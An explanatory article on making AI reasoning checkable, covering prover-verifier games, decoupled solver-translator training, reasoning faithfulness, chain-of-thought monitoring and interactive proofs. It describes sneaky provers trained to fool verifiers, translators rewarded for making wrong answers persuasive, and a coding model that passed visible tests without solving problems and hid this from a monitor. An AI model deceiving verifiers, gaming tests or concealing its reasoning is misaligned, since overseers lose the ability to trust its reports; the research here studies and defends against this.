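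People report more difficulty reading this working than these scores suggest. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants looking for errors in long chains of thought complained of repetition, missing summaries and abrupt jumps, and lost track when a model corrected itself partway through. Some looked things up online, which Kirchner and colleagues' contractors could not do. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati found in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) that people rated summaries of DeepSeek-R1's working as easier to understand than the working itself, and gave the highest ratings to correct reasoning generated by a conventional algorithm. These complaints and ratings are opinions about the text, and a reader who finds a solution clear can still miss an error in it.

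Zhu and colleagues examined the reasoning that two small open models showed to users at successive stages of training. The models became much more accurate, but model judges became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For one of the models, the judges' ability to catch a difficult group of wrong answers on GSM8K fell from 71.7 to 60.2 percent after training on raters' preferences. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent writing had made the errors more convincing. Polished writing can apparently make solutions harder to judge, as the correctness-only prover's deteriorating writing did.

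Among seven models of different sizes, the most accurate tended to give reasoning that helped judges least, especially when the answer was wrong. This may be partly because stronger models make their mistakes on harder problems.

### Would the benefit carry over to harder work?

Different weak readers seem to find the same texts useful, which is one reason for optimism. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models the beginning of a stronger model's correct working and had them finish the problem. They repeated this with longer portions and averaged the small models' accuracy. Two small models from different companies ranked the twelve stronger models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. The rankings would have differed more if legibility depended mostly on the particular reader.

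The ranking also predicted how well a small model could check complete solutions to competition maths problems. When the small model flagged a solution as wrong, it was more often right if the solution came from a model with more usable working. The correlation across models was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones, but the second figure fell to 0.48 after the researchers controlled for length.

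On graduate-level science questions, the relationship disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length. They think the small models lacked the knowledge to check the claims. A reader can redo a multiplication from what is on the page, but can't confirm the properties of an unfamiliar chemical that way, however clearly the solution states them. A person outside their field would have the same problem.

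In these experiments, more accurate models tended to produce less usable working, but the correlation was fairly weak (−0.39) and had clear exceptions. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of twelve for usable working, but Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first and was also among the most accurate. A capable model can therefore produce working that weaker readers can use, but training for accuracy alone doesn't ensure it.

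The 2024 experiment tested transfer from small models to people under favourable conditions. Grade-school solutions are short and fairly standard, and both a careful adult and a small model can check them line by line. Kirchner and colleagues found that the outcome depended on the verifier's size, but their main human study covered only a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute. The best size could be different on harder problems, and developers would need new human tests to find it. The main study used only problems that an ordinary adult could solve and included no deceptive solutions, so the new tests would have to include problems that readers can't solve themselves and wrong solutions written to deceive them.

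## How much accuracy does checkability cost, and can the cost be avoided?

The helpful prover in the 2024 experiment solved fewer problems than a prover trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*, a term they credit to a 2022 essay by their co-author Jan Leike. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, the 2026 paper by Kim and Lee, gives the accuracy as 60 percent after checkability training and 80 percent after training for correctness alone.

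Both figures are approximate because Kirchner and colleagues plotted their accuracies on graphs without printing the percentages. If the starting model solved about 40 percent of the problems, the figures are consistent with OpenAI's statement that checkability training achieved half the improvement of correctness-only training.

A loss of this size can cancel out what a reader gains from clearer solutions. Suppose that a reader misjudges 30 percent of the correctness-only prover's solutions and 15 percent of the checkable prover's, whether the solutions are right or wrong. (The figures are illustrative, but the ratio is close to the one that OpenAI reported for its contractors.)

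| Out of 100 problems | Correctness-only prover | Checkable prover |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions | 80 | 60 |
| Right solutions the reader accepts | 56 | 51 |
| Wrong solutions the reader accepts | 6 | 6 |

The reader accepts as many wrong answers from the checkable prover as from the other prover, and slightly fewer right answers. This comparison covers only honest mistakes, so a checkable prover could still be the better choice if deception is the main worry. For ordinary use, though, the training would be worthwhile only if it reduced accuracy less.

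The measured loss of accuracy may also be an overestimate. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the prover was less accurate but easier to read, though they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. The helpful prover was also still gaining accuracy in later rounds.

### One text with two jobs

In the 2024 experiment, the prover had to find the answer and justify it in the same text, but finding an answer can take much more writing than justifying it. Finding a factor of 8,633 by hand takes many failed divisions, while proving that it is a factor takes one line. A language model can build on the text it has already written, so its written working is part of the calculation. If training discourages failed attempts because they make a solution harder to check, the model has to get the method right the first time.

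The prover trained only for correctness solved each problem in several ways, which probably helped it catch mistakes but gave contractors more to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that training the prover to show legible working may have limited its accuracy, and that separating solving from explaining could reduce or eliminate this loss of accuracy.

Other features of the training could have contributed to the loss of accuracy. The helpful prover's reward put convincingness ahead of correctness, and the prover shared its weights with a sneaky prover that was learning to give wrong answers. Separating the working from the proof would change neither.

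### A solver and a translator

Kirchner and colleagues proposed training one model to find answers and another to turn its working into a well-written proof. Kim and Lee built such a system. They use ordinary reinforcement learning to train a *solver* for correctness alone, then freeze its weights. A second model, the *translator*, reads the problem and the solver's working and writes a new solution for the verifier.

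The translator plays two roles, each half the time:

- The *faithful translator* argues as convincingly as it can for the solver's answer.
- The *sneaky translator* argues as convincingly as it can for a wrong answer. It receives the correct answer so that it knows what to avoid, and it may borrow the solver's reasoning or invent its own.

The verifier reads solutions from both and estimates the probability that each final answer is correct. Kim and Lee call the arrangement a *decoupled prover-verifier game*, because the translator no longer has to solve the problem.

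In the theoretical version, the translator's reward meets the same two conditions as the prover's in the 2024 theorem, so it depends first on whether an answer suits the role and second on how convincing the answer is. But for the faithful translator, an answer suits the role if it matches the solver's, whether or not the solver is right.

Kim and Lee proved that a verifier and a faithful translator belong to a verifier-leading equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

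- the translator always gives the solver's answer;
- the verifier gives a score of 1 whenever the translator's answer is correct;
- the verifier gives a score of 0 to every solution with a wrong answer, whoever wrote it.

The translator copies the solver's answer because any other answer gets a lower reward, no matter how convincing the solution is. The other two conditions hold for much the same reasons as in the 2024 theorem.

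At such an equilibrium, the system is exactly as accurate as the solver, and the verifier identifies every mistake. If the solver were right 57 percent of the time, the verifier would accept those solutions and reject the other 43 percent. A real system could come closer to this than to the ordinary game's equilibrium, which requires a prover that never gets a problem wrong. But the decoupled theorem still assumes a verifier that can classify every solution perfectly.

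### No loss of accuracy, but is the result checkable?

Kim and Lee used the same two models as in their replication of the ordinary game, with the larger one as both solver and translator. They ran eight rounds of the decoupled game and tested each system on 1,024 grade-school maths problems.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
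| Solver's answers after translation | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Translation cost a tenth of a percentage point, or about one problem. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time.

The translator's instructions include the solver's final answer and tell it to end with that answer, so a translator that wrote nonsense and then copied the answer would also have scored 57 percent. The experiment shows that a language model can copy an answer reliably while training changes the rest of its text. To show that answers can be made checkable without losing accuracy, it would also have to show that the translations are as easy to check as the ordinary game's solutions.

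There is little evidence on that. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier improved. Kim and Lee also report that the faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured. They did no human study and, unlike Kirchner and colleagues, did not train new attackers against the finished verifiers.

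One of their samples shows how a shorter solution can be harder to check. The problem is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The trained solver multiplies 42 by 3 to get 126, adds 42 and answers 168. The untrained translator keeps both calculations but adds needless explanation. After eight rounds, the faithful translator states that 42 books were lent yesterday, calculates 126 for today, and then writes "Answer: 168". It leaves out the addition, despite instructions to make no logical leaps.

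The sneaky translator from the same round also gives 42 for yesterday and 126 for today, then answers 126. The two solutions differ mainly in the last line. To tell which is right, a reader has to notice that the question asks for a total and do the addition, which is easy here but would not be in a harder problem. Kim and Lee describe the short version as getting straight to the point, and a verifier that can add may well score it highly. The reward does not require the text to include the step that supports the answer.

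*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses a simple test that would catch this. A verifier has to predict the answer from the question and the reasoning. Without their last lines, the two library solutions are almost the same, so the verifier could hardly predict 168 from one and 126 from the other.

*Theoria* (2026) prevents such gaps by prescribing the format. It rewrites a solver's answer as a series of small changes, each justified by a citation, a computation or something given in the problem. A verifier checks whether the justification supports the whole change, so a jump from 126 to 168 with no computation would fail. In Kim and Lee's method, the translator instead learns what format the verifier accepts, so what it omits depends on what the verifier needs.

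The gap between 57 and 22 percent also overstates the benefit of separating the two jobs. The ordinary game in this experiment achieved only about 27 percent of the solver's improvement over the base model, compared with half in the 2024 experiment. One possible cause is that its prover began each round from a model that solved fewer than one problem in ten, whereas Kirchner and colleagues started from one that already did fairly well. Another, which Kim and Lee acknowledge, is that their ordinary prover did not reason before starting its proof. Letting one model reason privately first might have prevented much of the loss of accuracy without a translator. Kim and Lee leave that comparison for future work. It is the most relevant one for current reasoning models, which already write their working separately from their answers.

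### What the translator learns when the solver is wrong

The solver got 43 percent of the test problems wrong. In the theorem, the faithful translator's task on such problems is to make the wrong answer as convincing as possible. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that both translators are then trying to trick the verifier. This does no harm at equilibrium, because a sound verifier gives every wrong solution a score of 0. Before the game reaches equilibrium, or with a reader other than the trained verifier, the faithful translator could hide the solver's mistakes.

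The reward in the experiment differs from the one in the theorem. The translator writes four versions of each piece of the solver's working, and the researchers standardise the verifier's scores for the four to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A version that scores below average or changes the solver's answer gets a reward of −2. A version that keeps the answer and scores above average gets its standardised score if the solver was right, and the negative of that score if the solver was wrong.

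For example, suppose that all four versions keep the solver's answer and that the verifier's raw scores are 3, 1, −1 and −3.

| Standardised score | Order of preference in the theorem | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | First | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| 0.45 | Second | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| −0.45 | Third | −2 | −2 |
| −1.34 | Last | −2 | −2 |

If the solver is wrong, the second most convincing version gets the highest reward. The most convincing version is penalised for its persuasiveness, but it still gets a higher reward than either below-average version. This always holds with four versions, because none can have a standardised score above about 1.73.

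The training method compares each version's reward with the average of the other three. The most convincing version has a reward of −1.34, against an average of −1.48 for the others, so training makes it slightly more likely. Training increases the second version's likelihood much more and makes the two unconvincing versions less likely. In this example, the practical reward weakens the incentive to make a wrong answer convincing but doesn't remove it.

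When the solver is wrong, a user would want the translator either to correct the mistake or to present the solver's working plainly, with the mistake visible. A correction gets a reward of −2 because it changes the answer. A visible mistake will probably lower the verifier's score, and any version that scores below average also gets −2. The faithful translator isn't given the correct answer, so it often can't determine whether the solver was right. It will learn its habits partly from problems where the solver was right and more persuasive writing always earned a higher reward.

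A solver's messy working may contain clues to a mistake, such as two conflicting totals, and a translator that tidies it up could remove them. This matters most for human readers, who aren't regularly trained on convincing wrong solutions as the verifier is. Tests with human readers should therefore include translations of both wrong and right solver answers, and compare them with the original working.

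### The same answer for different reasons

"Faithful" has a narrower meaning in the decoupled game than in most research on AI reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a written record of reasoning faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model used to reach its answer. Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it ends with the solver's answer. They also tell the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but the training checks only the answer.

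For a maths problem, it may be acceptable for the translator to give a proof that the solver didn't use. If a solver recognises 8,633 as composite because the number appeared in its training data, and the translator writes "89 × 97 = 8,633", the user has a valid proof regardless of how the solver reached the answer. In a decision about a loan or a medical treatment, there may be no proof to check, and the user needs to know whether the system relied on a factor it should have ignored. A well-argued explanation that didn't reflect the system's actual reasons would then be misleading, even if the decision was defensible.

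Models often justify their answers with a different argument from the one they used in their reasoning. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas without clear answers. A judge model classified the main argument in each model's reasoning and in its later justification by type, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule. For every model the researchers could compare, the two arguments differed in type on at least 20 percent of the dilemmas. The models also defended their reasoning better than their justifications when asked critical questions about each.

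Some of this difference could come from the method. A text can contain several arguments, and a single judge may not always pick the same one as the most prominent. The researchers had only summaries of two models' reasoning, and those summaries may be inaccurate. They had to leave GPT-5.4 out of the comparison because its reasoning is encrypted.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three models, which reliably changed the answers, and then asked the models to explain the change. With the most extreme hints, the models failed to mention the inserted text more than 90 percent of the time and gave unrelated explanations instead. In those cases, someone who read only the explanation would have missed the hint, even though it was visible in the reasoning.

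A translator reads the solver's working and has instructions to preserve it, so its translations may stay closer to the original than these explanations did. But if a different argument raises the verifier's score, the translator is rewarded for using it.

### Should developers leave the solver's reasoning alone?

The main safety argument for a separate translator is that it keeps the verifier from influencing the solver's working. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's reasoning to look acceptable could teach the model to hide its intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) similarly warns that direct training on the chain of thought might make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. Developers could show users the translator's version and keep the original working for a monitor to inspect.

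This works only if the original stays readable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* also warns that reasoning could drift away from legible language as developers scale up reinforcement learning for correct answers. Leaving the solver's working alone removes the pressure to please a judge but does not prevent this drift. Kim and Lee's solver still wrote an easily readable solution to the library problem. A more capable solver trained for much longer might not, and a translator could then hide how unreadable the working had become.

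Readable working also reveals less than it appears to. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step of a model's reasoning affected its answer, then tested whether the important steps could be identified from the text. They could be identified reasonably well for wrong answers but hardly at all for right ones. A user who receives only a translation may therefore lose less insight into a correct answer than expected. The original reasoning is more useful when the answer is wrong, which is also when the translator has a reason to hide the error.

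Developers could instead train the reasoning itself to be more informative without training it against a judge. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that was specific to what they then did. Their method samples several pairs of reasoning and output for the same prompt, then asks how probable each output is after its own reasoning and after the others:

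reward = (1/length of output) × log[p(output | its own reasoning) / average p(output | each sampled reasoning)]

Suppose there are four samples, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the reasoning in each of the other three. The average is 0.35, and the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.35 is 0.83. If the output is equally likely after all four, the logarithm is zero, because the reasoning doesn't help predict what the model will do. The method also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, so that it can't easily raise its reward by inventing a private code.

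In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B to shorten its reasoning, which made the reasoning less complete and harder to follow. Their method then recovered 56 percent of the lost quality on difficult science questions while keeping 80 percent of the reduction in length. Accuracy on two other benchmarks stayed the same or improved.

Another experiment started with a small coding model that had learned to pass the tests it could see without solving the problem, and to hide this in its reasoning.

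| Coding model | Programs that solve the problem | Cheating programs that a monitor catches | Honest programs that the monitor flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After the training | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| After training without the penalty | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

Both accuracy and monitoring improved, so training a model's reasoning to be more informative doesn't have to reduce accuracy. But this model was already damaged when the training began, and the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. Without the penalty on changed outputs, the monitor caught more cheating but raised many more false alarms, and the model solved far fewer problems. Anwar and colleagues say further work must establish whether the gains last under continued training and hold up when a model deliberately tries to evade the monitor.

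Their method also differs in its aim, which is to help a monitor predict what the model will do from its reasoning, rather than to help a verifier decide whether an answer is right from its solution. Reasoning that clearly leads to a wrong answer would let a monitor predict that answer, even if a weak reader couldn't find the mistake.

Simple requirements for readability can have little effect on accuracy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for keeping its reasoning in one language, because the model otherwise mixed languages more and more as training went on. With the reward, its maths results stayed about the same and its coding results got slightly worse. Using one language is a much weaker requirement than convincing a sceptical verifier, so this small drop can't be compared directly with the 20-point drop in the 2024 experiment.

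Roytburg and colleagues found that, among existing models, more accurate ones have a weak tendency to write less usable working, even after controlling for length. Their tests of three *reward models*, which score text during training, suggest that this trade-off arises because developers haven't tried to avoid it, rather than because it is inevitable. On problems that every model had answered correctly, the scores were almost unrelated to how much a solution's working helped a weaker model. Training on such scores would do little to make a model's working more usable.

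## How much can one message prove, and what do more rounds add?

In the prover-verifier games described so far, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day argue that this format limits what a verifier can check, no matter how well training goes. They propose a game in which the verifier can ask questions, and use complexity theory to compare it with the one-message game.

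The theorem of Anil and colleagues assumes a verifier that no message can fool. Such a verifier would gain little from asking questions. Because it never accepts a false case, any conversation that ends in acceptance proves that the answer is yes. The prover could therefore write out the whole conversation, including the verifier's coin tosses, and send it as one message. The verifier would only have to check that its own part of the conversation followed the rules. Problems whose yes answers can be proved by short, checkable messages make up NP, so the original game covers only problems in NP.

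Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a verifier can settle every problem in *PSPACE* if it asks unpredictable questions and tolerates a small chance of error. These are the problems that a computer can solve with memory no larger than a fixed power of the input's length, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a fixed number of moves. A written proof would need a reply to everything the opponent might do. If the opponent has ten options on each of twenty turns, the proof would have to cover 10²⁰ sequences of moves. Most theorists believe that no short message can replace them.

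If the verifier can toss coins and tolerate some error, a single message gives a class called MA, which most theorists expect to equal NP. They expect the same of any fixed number of rounds, so reaching PSPACE would require a number of rounds that grows with the size of the problem, as well as tolerating error.

| Game | Provers | Exchange | Problems it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prover-verifier game | One | One message | NP |
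| Merlin-Arthur classifiers | Two, opposed | One message | MA |
| Hammond and Adam-Day's game | One | Questions and answers | PSPACE |
| Debate | Two, opposed | Several turns | PSPACE |
| Hammond and Adam-Day's two-prover game | Two, on the same side | Questions and answers | NEXP, where proofs can be exponentially long |

These classes describe what ideal players could achieve when the prover has unlimited computing power, not what two neural networks will learn.

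### Comparing two graphs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, and two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the nodes of one turns it into the other. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a simple test in which the verifier picks a random node in one graph and asks the prover for a similar node in the other. If the prover can supply one, the graphs are likely to be isomorphic.

Several questions in a row can reveal more than any one of them. Suppose a prover claims that a ring of six nodes has the same structure as two separate triangles. Every node in both graphs has exactly two neighbours, so a verifier that looks only at a node and its neighbours can't object to any single pair of nodes that the prover matches. But the verifier can ask for the counterparts of three consecutive nodes in the ring. To preserve the ring's links, the counterpart of node 2 must be next to those of nodes 1 and 3,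 which puts all three in the same triangle. The counterparts of nodes 1 and 3 are then linked, although nodes 1 and 3 are not. Any other answer breaks one of the ring's links, so the prover can't avoid a contradiction.

The prover could also have sent one longer message listing all six pairs, and the verifier could have checked every link. Isomorphism is therefore in NP, and questioning helps here only if messages are too short to hold the whole list.

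Questions are more useful when the prover claims that two graphs are *not* isomorphic. The verifier can secretly choose one of the graphs, rename its nodes at random and ask which graph it came from. A capable prover can always tell if the graphs are not isomorphic, but if they are, it has to guess, as in the earlier example with remainders. It is much less obvious how a single message could prove the claim, because it would have to rule out every possible renaming, and a graph with ten nodes has more than 3.6 million.

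### Equilibria without a perfect verifier

The theorem of Anil and colleagues requires a perfect rule, so it doesn't apply to the original game once errors are tolerated. A protocol is valid if its worst-case errors sum to less than one. Hammond and Adam-Day state in Proposition 7 that, without a perfect rule, being a verifier-first equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a protocol to be valid.

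They show that a protocol can be valid without being an equilibrium, using a game in which the input is 0, 1, 2 or 3 and the right answer is "yes" for 1 and 3. The prover's message is also a number from 0 to 3, but the rules restrict it to three strategies. In the example protocol, the prover sends 1 for odd inputs and 0 for even ones. The verifier always accepts the message 1, never accepts 3, accepts 0 with probability 3/8 and accepts 2 with probability 5/8. Every yes-case is therefore accepted, and no permitted prover strategy gets a no-case accepted more than 5/8 of the time, so the protocol is valid. But it isn't an equilibrium, because the prover would gain by sending 2 instead of 0 when the input is 2.

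This failure is fairly harmless, since the soundness error of 5/8 already allows for the prover's best lie. An equilibrium that isn't valid would be more serious. The numbers printed in the paper don't give an example of this, because the prover in the supposed equilibrium would gain by switching strategies, but a different example can show how it happens.

The difficulty arises because the original game uses average losses, while soundness depends on the worst input. Suppose a verifier can use rule A, rule B or a mixture of the two. Rule A is right on 990 of 1,000 inputs. On five of the others, the correct answer is yes but rule A rejects every message, and on the last five, the correct answer is no but some message always fools it. Rule B is right 80 percent of the time on every input, whatever the prover sends.

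| Verifier's strategy | Share of wrong answers | Average loss | Completeness error | Soundness error | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 1% | Infinite | 1 | 1 | No |
| 95% rule A, 5% rule B | 2% | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.96 | No |
| Rule B | 20% | 0.22 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |

A verifier that leads in the original game will choose the mixture, which has the lowest average loss. The mixture includes a little of rule B because the logarithmic loss is infinite when the verifier is certain of a wrong answer. The game therefore results in an invalid protocol even though a valid one is available.

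### A game built on the worst case

Hammond and Adam-Day's replacement game lets the verifier and prover take turns until the verifier decides to stop. Let W(yes) be the verifier's highest probability of error on any yes-case, and W(no) its highest probability of error on any no-case. The losses are:

verifier's loss = W(yes) + W(no)

prover's loss = W(yes) − W(no)

As in the original game, both players do better when the verifier accepts a true case, but the prover also does better when the verifier accepts a false one. In the example above, the verifier would choose rule B because its loss would be 0.4, compared with 2 for rule A and 1.92 for the mixture.

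Hammond and Adam-Day prove in Theorem 8 that if a problem has a valid proof system, a prover and verifier are valid exactly when they form an approximate verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. "Approximate" means that each player's loss may exceed its best possible loss by some margin. Hammond and Adam-Day set the verifier's margin at one minus the best loss it can guarantee. In the example, that margin is 0.6, so a verifier qualifies if its loss is below one, which is also the definition of validity. The theorem confirms that the losses express the right goal, but a protocol with errors of 0.49 and 0.5 also meets its condition.

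In classical proof systems, such a weak protocol can still be useful because repetition reduces its errors. If the verifier has a 40 percent chance of error on every input, it can run the protocol 101 times with fresh coin tosses and take the majority verdict, which is wrong about 2 percent of the time. A 40 percent error rate averaged over inputs would not be enough, because the verifier could always be wrong on some inputs, and repetition would not help with those.

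### Finding the worst case and the equilibrium

Training can measure errors only on the examples it has, and a random sample can easily miss the worst input.

Hammond and Adam-Day prove that minimising the average error on a large sample is enough under two conditions. The worst error in the sample must be close to the worst error on any input, and the strategy with the lowest average error must also do nearly as well as possible on the sample's worst example. The first condition holds if similar inputs always have similar error rates, because a large sample then contains something close to every possible input. Computer programs seem unlikely to meet this requirement, because changing one character can introduce a bug.

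Alternatively, the designers can add an adversary that searches for the inputs on which the verifier does worst. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that this leaves the game's equilibria essentially unchanged. But the adversary has to produce one input whose correct answer is yes and one whose correct answer is no, and know which is which. That could be difficult on the very problems where people need a verifier.

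The verifier also has to train against the prover's best reply, which is as hard to calculate here as in the original game. Each change in the prover can change which input is worst. In a summary for the 2025 ICLR conference, Hammond and Adam-Day wrote that "there is still much progress to be made on training algorithms". Their experiments left out some of the more advanced methods they had described, so the results are stronger evidence about the format of the exchange than about the new losses.

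### Testing the games on graphs and code

For the graph task, Hammond and Adam-Day generated 10,000 pairs of graphs with 7 to 11 nodes each. The prover and verifier were both neural networks in which each layer gives a node information from its neighbours. The prover had five of these layers and the verifier had two, so the verifier had information about less of the structure around each node.

Verifiers that could question a single prover learned to recognise matching pairs almost perfectly. The original game, debate and the two-prover game brought no improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, since a verifier that sends no messages can't ask about a random node, and they think this strategy is harder to learn with several provers. Messages could also name only a pair of nodes, so the prover in the original game could not send the full list needed for a proof. The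 experiment shows that two networks can learn to use questions, but it does not test the difference between NP and PSPACE.

The researchers also varied the verifier's size and compared a trained prover with one that sent random messages. The trained prover helped most when the verifier was too weak to do the task alone but strong enough to learn to use the answers.

The second task was to decide whether a Python program met its written specification. It used 4,877 programming problems, each with a correct human solution and a copy in which GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug. The median bug took seven single-character edits. GPT-4o played the prover, which always argued that the program was correct, and GPT-4o-mini played the verifier. Training consisted of eight rounds of *expert iteration*. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, kept those that had earned a model a reward,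 and retrained that model on them.

All the games improved accuracy modestly over a verifier trained alone. The multi-round game and its two-prover version did best, with a gain of about 11 percent.

The 11 percent gain depended partly on a training problem that had little to do with questioning. The lone verifier rejected too many programs from the start, and training made this worse. Expert iteration kept only conversations with a correct verdict for training, and since the verifier seldom accepted anything, most of its correct verdicts were rejections. In a second version of the training, the researchers replaced the verifier's verdict with the right answer in 80 percent of examples at first, then gradually reduced that share to zero. This raised the lone verifier's accuracy much more than that of the games, some of which became less accurate.

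The results on difficult cases favour the games somewhat more. Hammond and Adam-Day ran every test case ten times and counted those on which the verifier was wrong every time. Under the first training method, most of the games had substantially fewer such cases than the lone verifier, and the second method reduced the number further for every game. But a verifier that tossed a coin would be wrong ten times in a row on only 0.1 percent of cases, so a verifier can do well on this measure by being inconsistent as well as by being skilled. The verifiers also faced only the provers they had trained with, so the test is weak evidence of how they would do against a stronger prover.

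The printed conversations suggest that the verifiers had not learned to ask very searching questions. In one conversation after training, the verifier asks how a program handles ties, negative numbers and lists with one element. Each time, the prover says the program handles them correctly, and the verifier accepts. A prover could say the same about a faulty program. The verifier would have had something to check if it had asked what the program would print for a particular list.

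### Proofs that reveal only the answer

Hammond and Adam-Day also designed *zero-knowledge* versions of their games, in which the verifier should learn nothing except the answer. The earlier test with remainders has this property if the verifier follows the rules. The verifier already knows how its coin landed, so it learns from the prover's replies only that the prover can distinguish the two cases.

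The game adds two players. One is a second verifier that tries to extract extra information from the prover. The other is a *simulator*, which is given the answer and tries to reproduce the conversations between the prover and that verifier without talking to the prover. If it succeeds, the conversations contain no information beyond the answer. The prover must still put convincing the main verifier ahead of helping the simulator, because otherwise it could hide everything by always sending the same message.

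In the graph experiment, giving the prover a stronger incentive for secrecy generally made the conversations easier to simulate. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that such methods could prevent users from copying a model through its answers, or keep AI systems from learning dangerous abilities from each other. The methods would not suit a reader who wants to understand a solution, because they are designed to teach the verifier as little as possible.

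### Questioning models without training them

GPT-4o-mini judged programs more accurately after questioning GPT-4o, even before either model was trained for the game. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) studied this kind of questioning with newer models in *Trust but Verify*. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five separate claims. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest claim, for up to twelve turns. The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

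*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reanalyses these runs by whether the prover's initial answer was right. The next table shows the sum of two error rates, the share of right answers the verifier failed to accept and the share of wrong answers it accepted. The runs used all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and 513 from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set covering many academic fields.

| Prover and verifier | Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sum of the error rates |
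|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 67% | 15% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 54% | 4% | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 57% | 38% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 73% | 37% | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 25% | 32% | 1.07 |

These errors are averages for a prover that is trying to answer correctly, so a sum below one doesn't make a protocol valid. A sum above one is still a bad sign. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku was more likely to accept Sonnet's wrong answers than its right ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku challenged what it partly understood and accepted what it couldn't evaluate at all. The figure for Gemini and Flash-Lite is very uncertain because the prover got only eight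 answers wrong.

The figures for Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA Diamond also need some caution, because the share of accepted answers that were right is 84 percent in *Trust but Verify* but 94 percent in the later paper.

Haiku accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 honest mistakes on GPQA Diamond (15 percent), compared with 6 to 9 percent of deliberately wrong answers in the deception tests described earlier. Honest mistakes probably occur mostly on hard questions, where Haiku is also weakest, whereas the deceptive prover had to defend wrong answers to easy questions too.

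Questioning should also be compared with simpler uses of the same computation. Sedoc and colleagues asked Sonnet each GPQA Diamond question eight times and kept only the answers that were the same every time. They kept answers to 72 percent of the questions, and 91.5 percent of those answers were right. When Haiku instead had to challenge Sonnet at least once before accepting an answer, it accepted answers to 65 percent of the questions, and 89.9 percent of those were right. This took about six model calls per question instead of eight. The two methods caught different errors, though. Haiku declined to accept eight of twelve wrong answers that Sonnet had given all eight times.

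In another test, Sonnet played both roles in a single response. The accepted answers were still 84 percent right, but so were 70 percent of the answers it didn't accept, compared with 52 percent when Haiku was the verifier. A separate verifier seems to have been better at identifying which answers to withhold.

### When is a question evidence?

A plausible reply to a challenge doesn't necessarily make a claim more likely to be true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* counts a question as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, no matter how the prover answers. The paper also allows for a human verifier who makes mistakes.

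Its main example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, for example that one speaker's two sessions don't overlap. They then pick one at random, ask the model for the relevant entries and compare them with the records. If there are 100 requirements and one fails, each check, if done correctly, has a 1 percent chance of finding the failure.

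Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check if the organiser makes no mistake, here 0.99. Let c be the lowest probability that the organiser carries out the check correctly. If every botched check counts as a pass, a false claim passes with a probability of at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The organiser starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by q̄ after every passed check. The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable risk of being fooled. The paper proves that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to everything that has happened so far.

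Each extra check is also another chance to reject a true claim. If a is the lowest probability that an honest model supplies adequate information, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim after n checks is (a × c)ⁿ, provided these probabilities stay the same. For the schedule, with c = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the organiser needs 332 passed checks, so the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is practically zero even if the model's information is always adequate. With c = 0.999, the organiser needs 299 checks and the guaranteed chance rises to 74 percent. Going through the whole list once would take only 100 checks.

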